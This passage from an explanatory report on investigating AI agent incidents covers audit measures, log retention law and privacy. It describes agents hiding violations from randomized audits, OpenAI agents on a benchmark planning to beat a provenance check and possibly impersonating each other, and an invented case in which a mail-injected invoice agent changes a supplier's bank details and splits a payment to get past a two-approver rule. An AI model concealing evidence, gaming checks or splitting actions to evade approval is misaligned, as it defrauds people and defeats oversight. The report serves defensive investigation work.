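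Nian and colleagues set a minimum for each measure, so a high score on one can't compensate for a low score on another. They leave the choice of minimums as an open problem. They treat three further measures as diagnostic: the delay before a violation becomes detectable, the average length of the recovered chain, and the time needed to verify the record.

The measures are hard to apply in practice because the auditor needs to know how many steps took place. Someone working only from the log in the example would see four steps and might calculate 100% coverage. The true count of seven has to come from another source, such as the database's own log or a test run whose steps the auditor knows in advance.

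### Why one missing field can prevent a verdict

A finding of "comply" or "violate" requires every field the rule needs to appear somewhere in the relevant entries. If one of those fields appears in none of them, neither finding is possible and the rule is undecidable.

Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from how they define a decidable rule. It is still useful to whoever designs the log.

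The result doesn't work in reverse, because a log can contain every necessary field somewhere and still not settle whether a rule was followed. If the log has the amount but no approval field for Monday's payment, and the approval but no amount for Tuesday's, an auditor may be unable to tell whether Monday's payment followed the rule that payments above €1,000 need approval. An operator also has to be careful about which fields it calls necessary. If the log has an approval for every payment, then every payment above €1,000 was approved, and the missing amounts don't matter for that rule.

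### How strong the evidence for the framework is

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of evidence. The tests of Aegis are the most direct, although Aegis records only part of the delegation chain.

The survey of existing agents offers only indirect evidence about whether their records can be trusted. A code scanner reported 617 security problems in six open-source projects, and 64% of them involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The argument is that a project with poor security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scanner did not measure whether anyone could audit the agents. The count is also uncertain, because only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner reported 680 findings in OpenClaw and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false alarms.

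The third set concerns what an investigator can recover when logs are missing. The method hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes, so that someone with the key can work out which agent wrote which part. It assigned between 82% and 87% of the text fragments to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' names, accuracy fell to between 22% and 24%, though other methods reached 4% at best. The evidence on authorship is direct, but an operator has to set up the signals beforehand, and an investigator can't use them to tell whether a payment was approved. The researchers also didn't audit a single working system from start to finish.

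Even so, they turn the framework into a short "Auditability Card" that a vendor can fill in. It has one question for each part of the verdict and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. For Aegis, the sixth answer is that the tool has no built-in recovery and depends on outside evidence.

### Auditing an agent that can hide what it did

These methods assume that the prospect of an audit doesn't change the evidence. But an agent that expects an audit might behave better, or it might put more effort into concealment. Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model to examine that choice in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*

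In the economist Gary Becker's standard theory, a penalty deters an offence when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so a large penalty can make up for rare inspections. People's wealth limits how large a fine they can pay. The company that trains an AI agent writes the agent's objective, so it can make the penalty in that objective as large as it likes. But the company still has to act on evidence that the agent may be able to alter.

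In the model, the agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it takes the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much to conceal, for instance by rewriting its command history. Concealment directly reduces the agent's utility but also lowers the chance that an audit will find anything. The training company commits in advance to choosing audits at random and sets the size of the penalty.

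Suppose two agents can break a rule. One would gain 5 units and the other 10. The penalty is 50 units, and an audit finds an open violation 90% of the time. Hiding the violation reduces the agent's gain by 6 units and lowers the chance of detection to 10%.

| Audit rate | Agent that gains 5 | Agent that gains 10 | Chance of catching the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 4.5% |
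| 25% | Obeys | Violates and hides it | 2.5% |

At the 25% audit rate, the second agent would lose by violating openly, since the expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.9 × 50 = 11.25. If it hides the violation, concealment reduces its payoff by 6 but the expected penalty is only 1.25, so it still gains 2.75. Auditing five times as often has stopped one agent and made the other harder to catch. The central result is that more auditing deters some violations, while those that remain become better hidden. An operator that noticed only the falling catch rate could conclude that its agents were behaving better than they were.

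The audit rate needed to stop an agent is, in simplified symbols:

```
p* = (1/S) × max over c of [ (g − k(c)) / d(c) ]
```

S is the penalty, g is the gain, k(c) is the cost of concealment method c, and d(c) is the chance that an audit finds the violation after that concealment. The maximum corresponds to the agent's best option, which may be no concealment at all. For the agent that gains 10, the best option is hiding the violation, and the formula gives a necessary audit rate of (10 − 6) / 0.1 / 50 = 80%. If the penalty is 1,000 instead of 50, the necessary rate falls to 4%. But if the agent can erase all the evidence for 6 units, d is zero and the necessary rate is infinite, which means no penalty or number of audits will stop it.

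Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold. The evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must be unable to learn beforehand which actions the auditor will check, and the available penalty must be larger than the loss of the task's reward. If the agent can easily erase the evidence, the remaining options are to make concealment harder or to make violations less rewarding, for example by giving credit for stopping when a task is impossible.

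They apply this to the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would lose them credit they were unlikely to earn anyway. The agents also expected a check on how they had found their answers and looked for ways to defeat it, although OpenAI's scorer made no such check. On this account, the evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it, and OpenAI's failures were in how large it made the penalty and when it chose what to audit.

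The paper is theoretical and has no measurements of how often real agents conceal more when audits increase. Gans and Holden assume in their model that the agent correctly understands its chances and acts on them. They accept that a penalty written into training may not change what a real agent prefers to do.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports a related experiment on how audits affect a model trained against an imperfect automatic scorer. Occasional audits supplied a more trustworthy score. With the expected fine held constant, frequent mild audits produced better models than rare severe ones, whereas in Becker's theory the two should work equally well. The researchers attribute part of the difference to how much the training signal varied. Random audits were as efficient as audits aimed at suspicious answers. With targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just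 below the threshold for suspicion, much like an agent splitting one large payment into five small ones. The experiment measured answer quality and did not test whether the models would tamper with evidence.

An operator that rents its model can't set the penalties used in the model's training, so it should concentrate on the other conditions. It can keep the records where the agent can't access them and choose which payments to audit only after the agent has made them.

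### What a court asks

A record may also have to satisfy a judge. Rules vary by country, but the US Federal Rules of Evidence are a useful example because they cover electronic records in some detail. Under Rule 901, a party that offers a record must authenticate it by producing enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. For a computer log, one way to do this is to describe the system that produced the log and show that it gives accurate results.

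Rule 902 allows a written certificate from a qualified person to replace live testimony in many cases. One kind of certificate covers records generated by an electronic system, and another covers copies identified by a method such as a digital fingerprint. An operator therefore needs someone who understands how the harness and gateway write their logs and can explain this if challenged.

US courts also restrict hearsay, which is broadly a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. An exception covers business records made at or near the time of an event as part of a regular practice. A log the gateway writes every day fits this exception better than a timeline prepared for lawyers after the incident. Courts often treat purely automatic data, such as a connection time, as outside the hearsay rule because no person made a statement. The status of text written by a model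 is less settled, and a single transcript can contain a manager's message, an automatic timestamp and a model's explanation.

Authentication is harder when agents can write under any name they choose. Losey's *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* describes how one of OpenAI's agents warned that another might be impersonating others on the message board, and how the agents discussed signing their messages. A name in a transcript is therefore weak proof of who wrote a message unless a credential or a separate log supports it.

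The chain of custody is the history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. For an agent's log, it should include who exported the file, when, from which system and using what search, along with the file's fingerprint and every later transfer. Investigators should work on a copy and leave the exported file untouched. In US courts, a gap in this history often reduces the evidence's weight rather than excluding it, but the other side will ask about the gap.

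Losey recommends preserving the raw data, the model and system context, and the decisions people made during the response. If AI helped reconstruct the incident, he would keep that work too. The model used, its instructions and the data it examined may matter if an opponent disputes the reconstruction. The advice seems sound, given the mistakes OpenAI's models made when analysing the Hugging Face transcripts.

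### What access an outside investigator needs

An investigator can only judge the records they are given access to. *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (METR, July 2026) sets out the questions an investigation should answer and the access it might require. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish what the agent did, which safeguards were active, whether it deceived anyone and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. METR also wants them to look for the behaviour's origin in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it.

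| Access | What it can help to establish | Who can usually grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environment in which the agent ran | What the agent did and how its reasoning developed | The operator |
| The ability to run the models involved | Whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations | The model provider, or the operator while the version is available |
| Interviews with staff | Which safeguards were on, and what people knew | The operator and the provider |
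| Searches of the training data by AI classifiers | How often similar incidents occurred in training | The provider |
| Tests that remove parts of the training data | Whether those parts caused the behaviour | The provider |

Most operators can provide the transcripts and arrange interviews with their own staff, which is usually enough to establish how a payment went wrong. The training data matters more for explaining why the model was inclined to act as it did. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

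The investigator also has to be independent of the agent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a way to grade that independence. In one of its examples, an agent checks purchase orders against invoices and writes a monthly statement on its own exceptions, which earns the lowest grade, 0. The grade stays at 0 when the company's internal audit team runs a second agent on the provider's logs, because that agent uses the same family of models and the same connections to other systems. Even with a separate team and better evidence, the second agent may make the same mistake as the first. The scheme also requires a named human to sign the audit opinion.

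Financial ties can also compromise an auditor's independence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms in this role should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not yet settled. An operator faces a smaller version of the same conflict if it asks the firm that installed its agent to investigate the agent's mistakes.

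When a company restricts financial auditors' access and they can't obtain enough evidence, they qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and they state why. An operator can give an outside investigator the same right by contract, so that the published findings include the questions the investigator could not answer from the available records.

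## What must be kept, for how long, and at what cost to privacy and budget?

An outside investigator may arrive months after an incident, when the operator has already deleted some of its records. The law sets a minimum period for keeping logs for a few kinds of agent. Operators of other agents have to choose their own period, and privacy law and storage costs are both reasons to choose a short one.

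### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has different rules for deployers and providers. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, and a provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An operator that buys a finished agent is normally a deployer. An operator that builds an agent around a rented model may also be a provider, because the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use.

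The Act's logging duties apply only to systems it treats as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* requires the provider to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

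Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. If the invoice agent were high-risk, the operator would have to keep the transcripts that the agent's harness writes, but Article 26 would not require it to obtain the model provider's copy of the prompts. A company that only supplies a tool may be neither the agent's provider nor its deployer, in which case neither duty covers its log.

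The Act prescribes log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the Act has no equivalent list for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. An operator could therefore keep its logs for the full period and still be unable to tell which account received a payment.

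They also warn that six months may be too short for an attack carried out in stages. In the earlier example, the false account number entered the invoice agent's memory in March and the payment went out in June. If the supplier complains in October, an operator that deletes records after six months will still have the record of the June payment, but it will have deleted the record of the March entry in September.

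None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed whether or not the standards are finished.

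A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An operator that replaces its agent's model every few months would be unwise to rely on this exemption.

### Which agents the Act leaves out

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents are not a separate category, so their classification depends on their use. Annex III covers high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk. An agent that pays invoices, writes code or sorts email usually would not, even if it could do serious damage. The Omnibus clarifies that automation or service efficiency alone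 does not make software a safety component of a product. The logging duties would most likely not cover the Replit database deletion or the deletion of emails belonging to Meta's safety director.

An agent's classification can change, though. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties if it gives a system a new, high-risk purpose, such as using a general office agent to screen job applicants. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding, but an operator would be sensible to record what it uses each agent for and when that changed.

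### Sector rules with longer periods

Older industry-specific rules often require longer retention than the AI Act does. They apply to the record or the business, whether a person or an agent did the work.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What they must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard | Businesses that handle card data | Audit logs | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available |
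| New York's financial cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500 | Financial companies licensed in New York | Records for reconstructing material transactions; audit trails for detecting cyberattacks | Five years; three years |
| MiFID II, the EU's investment-services directive | Investment firms | Communications about client orders | Five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks |

PCI DSS is an industry standard that card companies enforce by contract, and the other two are law. The New York rule is the closest to what someone investigating an agent needs, because it states the purpose of the records as well as how long to keep them. If an agent at a New York insurer made a large payment, an investigator could hardly reconstruct the transaction from a log without the amount or the recipient.

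### Reporting deadlines

Operators often have to report an incident before they fully understand it. The shortest deadlines come from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms, and NIS2, a directive for sectors such as energy, transport and health. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in any sector. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose material cyberattacks.

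| Rule | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Interim report within 72 hours of the first; final report a month after that |
| NIS2 | Early warning within 24 hours | Fuller notification within 72 hours; final report a month later |
| GDPR | Within 72 hours, where feasible | Missing details in stages |
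| SEC | Within four business days of deciding that the incident is material | Amendment when missing facts become available |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Within 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Complete report after an incomplete first one |

Some of these rules require figures that only good records can supply. Under DORA, a firm considers the number of clients and transactions affected when it decides whether an incident is major. Under the GDPR, a company should report the approximate number of people and records involved, if possible. To calculate these numbers after an agent emails customer data to a stranger, the operator needs the log of what the agent read and sent.

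According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), EU governments agreed in October on a position that would extend the GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach from 72 to 96 hours and require a report only when the breach is likely to cause a high risk to people. Talks with the European Parliament had not yet begun, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so an operator should plan for 72 hours.

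Article 73 of the AI Act puts the main reporting duty on the provider of a high-risk system. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that "immediately" means within 24 hours in the Commission's draft guidance. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the deployer.

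Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. An operator that built its own high-risk agent could break this rule by rewriting the agent's instructions an hour after an incident. It is safer to stop the agent and save its configuration than to repair the agent at once.

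The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a compromised agent therefore falls outside Article 73 unless the compromise has caused such harm. For Annex III systems, the Act requires providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law to report only violations of fundamental rights.

Sources disagree about when Article 73 takes effect. Pustozerova and colleagues give 2 August 2026, while the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, give the later dates for high-risk systems. The Omnibus supports the earlier date, because it postponed the main parts of Chapter III and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III also contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see which systems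 Article 73 could cover before December 2027.

### Standards for agent logs

Technical standards could specify the record fields that the law omits, but they are at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The paper proposes a project and does not set requirements. It asks for comments on how existing identity standards could apply to agents and how to link an agent's actions to the authority behind them.

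A 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging, covers common logging capabilities and a shared structure for the information in a log. An operator should check whether the final version is out before naming the standard in a contract. It should still list the fields it needs, because a general standard for AI systems may leave out details such as the receiving account or the text on an approval screen.

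The Commission also has to issue guidelines on how Articles 12 and 26 apply, which may clarify what a high-risk agent's log should contain.

### Why an operator should not simply keep everything

A full record of an agent's context is a copy of whatever the agent read. For the invoice agent, that includes names, bank details and email threads in which an employee mentions an illness. A coding agent may read a file of passwords. An agent in the legal department may read confidential advice from the company's lawyers. If the company gives the whole log to an outsider, it could lose the right to withhold that advice.

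Under the GDPR's data minimisation rule, a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. It must also delete or anonymise the data when it no longer needs to identify people for that purpose. Investigating incidents is a legitimate purpose, but the possibility of needing an email one day is a weak reason to keep every email for ten years. However, nobody knows in advance which text will matter. A remark about someone's illness may look irrelevant, but the next line of the same email could contain a hidden instruction to the agent. Pustozerova and colleagues want operators to save as much of the context as possible, but acknowledge that researchers have yet to study in depth how to balance this against privacy and storage costs.

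Attackers might also steal logs. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker might even cause an incident at a competitor so that the mandatory report reveals trade secrets. They distinguish the evidence an operator keeps from the smaller part it discloses, and suggest different levels of detail for a public report, an attempt to reproduce the incident and a court case. An operator can keep a complete transcript and report only the kind of failure, the number of people affected and the loss.

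Many companies now use AI to search logs and respond to problems, which creates a further risk. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* warns that false entries could lead such a system to take the wrong action. If one agent copies an invoice into its log, text planted in the invoice could reach a second agent that reads the log. An agent that analyses logs therefore shouldn't be able to make payments or delete anything.

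### Ways to store less, and what each costs an investigator

An operator can reduce what a log exposes without discarding all of it. Suppose it wants to protect account number 90417.

| Method | What the everyday log contains | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the field out | Nothing | Any way to learn the account from this log |
| Redact it | "[account removed]" | The number, and whether two payments went to the same account |
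| Use a consistent code | "Account A17" every time | The number, unless a lookup table survives |
| Store a fingerprint | A short code computed from the number | The ability to discover an account nobody already suspects |
| Encrypt it in a separate store | A reference to the full copy | Time spent on getting approval, or everything if the key is lost |

Redaction is the simplest method, but it is risky for agents. A filter looking for digits will miss "nine-zero-four-one-seven" in an email and may delete an invoice number that the investigator needs. If the filter runs before anything is stored, nobody can correct its mistakes later. The operator should therefore redact only the everyday log and keep the originals in a restricted store for a limited time.

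A consistent code is better for finding patterns. An investigator who sees that five suppliers' payments all went to "Account A17" has a strong lead without knowing the account number. The log usually remains personal data for the operator, because the operator holds the lookup table. But the change Lewis Silkin describes would clarify that it might not be personal data for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This could make it easier to share coded logs with outside investigators.

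Fingerprints don't protect short values well. There are only 100,000 possible five-digit account numbers, so anyone with the log could fingerprint them all in less than a second and see which one matches. A keyed fingerprint prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. With the key, an investigator can check whether a suspected account appears in the log. But if the original is gone and there are too many possible numbers to try, as with long international account numbers, the investigator can't recover the number from the fingerprint.

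For passwords, as for access tokens, a keyed fingerprint is enough, because an investigator almost never needs the full value.

Keeping the content encrypted in a separate store preserves the most evidence. An operator can use a different key for each task and store the keys away from both the logs and the agent. Deleting a key when the retention period ends makes every copy of that task's content unreadable, including copies on old backups. This can also satisfy a person's request to erase their data, though the GDPR has an exception for data that a company needs for legal claims. Losing a key early would destroy the evidence, so the operator needs a protected backup of the keys and should test it.

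### What a year of full records costs

The storage cost depends mostly on how the operator saves the context. Suppose the invoice agent handles 40 tasks a day and makes ten model calls per task. The context starts at 8,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with every call, and each token takes up about four bytes.

| Record | Assumed size | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context of every model call | 170,000 tokens per task | 27.2 MB | 9.9 GB |
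| Original invoices | 40 files of 500 KB | 20 MB | 7.3 GB |
| Entries for tool calls and gateway decisions | 400 entries of 2 KB | 0.8 MB | 0.3 GB |
| Copies of approval screens | 10 images of 300 KB | 3 MB | 1.1 GB |
| Total | | 51 MB | 18.6 GB |

If cloud storage costs 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping these records for a year costs about $5. An operator that always holds the last six years of records pays about $31 a year. For an agent of this size, storage cost is no reason to delete anything, and privacy is the better argument for deletion.

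If a company runs 1,000 coding agents and each makes 1,000 model calls a day with an average context of 100,000 tokens, the contexts alone come to 400 GB a day, or 146 TB a year. Storing a year's contexts for another year would cost about $40,000 at the same price. A service that also makes the text searchable usually charges much more.

Most of that volume is repetition, because each call contains nearly everything from the call before it. The operator can store each piece of text once and record which pieces went into each call and in what order. If each call adds 2,000 new tokens, the yearly total falls from 146 terabytes to about 3, and the cost falls to about $800. An investigator can still rebuild the exact context of any call. But one damaged piece affects every call that used it, so the operator should keep a second copy.

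These estimates leave out staff time, which can easily exceed the storage bill. Staff have to run the filters, manage the keys and remove confidential material before sharing a transcript with an outsider.

### What companies actually discard

Many companies keep far fewer logs than an investigator would like. In a Dynatrace survey of 450 senior IT leaders at large enterprises, reported by Help Net Security, half of the organisations drop or never collect an average of 86% of their logs, even after filtering. The enterprises spend an average of nearly $2.5 million a year on logging tools, and two thirds say their approach to managing logs costs more than it is worth.

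Dynatrace sells log-management software, so it benefits if companies believe their current tools are too expensive and force them to throw away data. Many log entries are routine messages that a server is running normally, so the 86% figure doesn't mean that 86% of the useful evidence is gone. Even so, the survey gives an operator good reason to check its own settings.

Some companies save money by keeping only a sample of log entries, which suits performance monitoring but can ruin an audit record. If a system keeps a random 14% of entries and an incident has seven important steps, the chance of keeping all seven is 0.14⁷, or about one in a million. Keeping every entry for 14% of tasks is much better, but it still misses 86% of incidents. Companies rarely delete entries purely at random, and an operator can exempt payments, deletions, approvals and permission changes from sampling. In the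 storage estimate above, even the entries for all of the invoice agent's tool calls and gateway decisions take up less than 2% of the space.

According to Help Net Security, the teams that decide what to delete often have spending targets and do not investigate incidents. An engineer may turn off a log that looks repetitive without knowing it is the only independent record of the agent's connections.

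In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes how companies lose evidence of "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without the company's approval. In her experience, firewall logs of connections to AI services are likely to disappear first, and these often give the clearest evidence of what data left the company and when. Evidence that exists only in a computer's working memory is even more fragile, because anything the user does next can overwrite it.

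Wityak also describes many cases in which responders asked for logs and the company replied three days later that it couldn't find them or had never stored them. The GDPR's entire reporting period is three days. This is one practitioner's account, and companies that call in emergency responders may be worse prepared than most. An operator can easily check whether it has the same problem by asking its staff to produce a specific log from last month.

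### A retention schedule

With tiered retention, an operator keeps recent records where staff can search them immediately, moves older ones to cheaper storage, and deletes each kind of record at a different age. The periods below are suggestions for an agent that handles payments. If the law requires a longer period, that takes priority, and the operator would have to justify how long it keeps personal data.

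| Record | Searchable at once | Total period |
|---|---|---|
| Full contexts, model outputs and retrieved documents | 90 days | 13 months, encrypted |
| Tool calls, gateway decisions, approvals and changes in the payment system | 12 months | Six years |
| Memory writes and configuration changes | While the entry or setting is in use | As long as the actions that relied on it |
| Network and process logs | 90 days | 12 months |

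A thirteen-month retention period gives a supplier time to discover a missing payment when it closes its yearly accounts. After that, an investigator could still establish that the agent paid account 90417 and that d.okafor approved it, but would no longer have the email that led the agent to use that account. Records of writes to the agent's memory need a different rule because a false entry can remain harmless for years before a task relies on it. If an operator deletes the oldest of these records first, it could lose the one that shows where an entry still in use came from.

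Searchable storage matters most in the first days of an investigation. Some archive services take many hours to return a file, which could use up half of a 24-hour deadline.

Retention periods should also reflect how long people have to object. Surapani and colleagues argue that anyone on whose behalf an agent acts should be able to contest the action afterwards. If customers can challenge a charge for two years, keeping full contexts for 13 months is not long enough for an agent that issues charges.

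Regulators may ask why the operator chose a given retention period. Wityak advises companies that put off addressing a risk to write down why, what protects them in the meantime and when they will review the decision. The same advice applies to logs an operator chooses not to keep. She thinks a company can defend a reasoned decision, but that regulators and insurers can hold a record of an identified and then forgotten problem against it.

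The operator has to stop automatic deletion as soon as it learns of an incident. It should name someone who can suspend deletion at any hour in every store that holds relevant records, and should test that the suspension works. The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep data and documents it needs to check compliance. The office can pursue an infringement for up to five years, so such an order may arrive long after a log kept for six months has been deleted.

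## How would one incident be reconstructed, and what does each missing record cost?

On Tuesday 3 March 2026, the invented company's invoice agent reads an email that appears to come from a supplier, Hallam Paper. The sender claims that Hallam has changed banks and asks the company to update its records before the next payment. The agent replaces the account number in the supplier register, then tries to pay a genuine invoice for €18,800.

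The gateway blocks the payment because anything over €10,000 needs two approvers. The agent then submits two payments of €9,400, each small enough for one approver. A clerk, d.okafor, approves both from a screen that lists only the supplier's name and the amount. Nobody notices until Monday 13 April, 41 days later, when Hallam phones to ask why its invoice is still unpaid.

### The first day

The company must first prevent another payment to the false account. Shutting the agent down would do this, but it would erase whatever the process holds in memory. Drawing on his experience leading AWS's customer incident response team, Saul (2025) warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that killing an agent can also corrupt data in the systems that depend on it.

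Responders can leave the agent running but stop it from acting by revoking its credentials at the payment system, the supplier register and the mail server. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), an anonymous playbook, ranks the ways to stop an agent by how much evidence they destroy. It recommends revoking credentials if that is enough, then disconnecting the network, then freezing the process with its memory intact, and killing the process only as a last resort. The playbook relies on public accounts of incidents and hasn't been tested in a real one, but the order makes sense when the agent does its damage through other systems.

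Microsoft's *Incident Response Workflow*, a guide for one of the company's agent toolkits, instead tells responders to activate the kill switch immediately in a critical incident. That is the better choice if the agent is still causing damage and nobody can cut off its access quickly.

After 41 days, the running process will probably hold nothing about 3 March. It is still worth freezing, because the agent may be working on another supplier's invoice with a similar email in its context.

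Next, the company suspends automatic deletion, starting with the records due to be deleted soonest. If the mail filter keeps its logs for 45 days, it will delete the 3 March entry on Friday.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* proposes an order for copying evidence, adapted from a guideline for ordinary computers, that starts with whatever disappears soonest. The AI processor's memory, the assembled context and network traffic in transit come first, because they usually survive only if somebody was recording them at the time. The host machine's memory comes next, followed by logs, document stores, and the agent's saved traces and notes. The model's weights and training data come last because they change least. They may best explain the agent's behaviour, but a company that rents its model can't get them.

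On day 41, the company therefore starts with the frozen process and the logs about to expire, then copies anything people are still editing, including the supplier register. A clerk will want to correct Hallam's bank details at once, and in a system without change history the correction would overwrite the false number. The company should export the entry and any change history before anyone edits it.

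The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident. If the agent can make payments, revoking its credentials first is safer, because this takes minutes and doesn't alter the agent's memory, while copying could take hours.

The company also sends preservation requests that day, naming the account, the period and the records it wants. The first request goes to the bank, in case it can still recall some of the money. The mail host may have the original email with the technical headers that help to trace it, but if the agent deleted the email after reading it, the host may have purged it after about 30 days. The model provider's routine copy of the prompts expired on 2 April, eleven days before anyone knew of the loss, but a request can still save any session that the provider's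 safety systems flagged.

AI Investigations advises responders to wait before asking the agent why it acted, because a fluent but invented answer can influence everyone's memory of events. For the same reason, d.okafor and the other staff involved should each write down what they remember before they compare notes or read the agent's output.

### Building the timeline

SC Media recommends working backwards from the event that triggered the investigation. The bank statement lists two payments of €9,400 to account 90417. The investigator looks up their payment numbers in the payment system's log, where each entry includes a tool call identifier. The gateway's records show that those calls belong to task 8114, and searching the other logs for that task finds most of the remaining entries.

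| Corrected time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12:40 | Email 5521 arrives | Mail server |
| 09:14:05 | The harness sends the email's text to the model | Saved context |
| 09:14:22 | The agent changes supplier 311's account from 55208 to 90417 | Transcript and supplier register |
| 09:15:10 | The gateway blocks a payment of €18,800 because it needs two approvers | Gateway |
| 09:15:41 and 09:15:43 | The agent requests two payments of €9,400, and the gateway holds each for one approver | Gateway |
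| 09:31:02 and 09:31:09 | d.okafor approves both | Approval records, with copies of the screen |
| 09:31:03 and 09:31:10 | The payment system accepts payments 66502 and 66503 | Payment system |
| 14:05 | The bank sends both payments to account 90417 | Bank statement |

The first and last records in this table don't carry the task identifier, because the mail server numbered the email before the task existed and the bank doesn't use the company's identifiers. The saved context links the email to the task because the harness stored the message number beside the text. The payment numbers link the task to the bank statement.

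Identifiers also help investigators find missing records. If an entry names event 3107 as its cause and no log contains event 3107, the investigator knows that a record is missing and roughly where it belongs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) relies on this to reconstruct a run from partial evidence. The paper describes its records as complete by construction, but that can be true only of actions that pass through the system it proposes. If a payment were made by another route, no entry would refer to the missing record, so the investigator could not detect the gap this way.

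The investigator had to correct one of the times. The register's own log records the change of bank details at 09:16:24, after the agent had requested both smaller payments. Without the correction, the investigator would have concluded that the gateway had accepted requests to pay an account that was not yet in the register, and would have started looking for a fault in the gateway's account check.

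The transcript shows that the register's clock was wrong. The harness sent the update at 09:14:22 and received the reply at 09:14:23, so the change must have happened between those times. More generally, if the harness sends a call at time s and gets the reply at time r, and the other system logs the call at time t, that system's clock is ahead of the harness's clock by an amount within these limits:

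```
t − r  ≤  clock difference  ≤  t − s
```

Here the difference is between 2 minutes 1 second and 2 minutes 2 seconds. The investigator should check the harness's clock against the gateway's in the same way, and repeat the calculation for other calls that day in case a clock drifted or somebody reset it. The report should keep the original times beside the corrected ones so others can check the correction.

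### Where the account number came from

The number 90417 appears in the email and in nothing else the model received before the change, which is strong evidence that the agent took it from the email. In a note in the transcript, the agent also cites "in-3" as the basis for its update. That label is the harness's short name for one of the inputs, so it identifies the email only if the harness saved a table matching labels to records.

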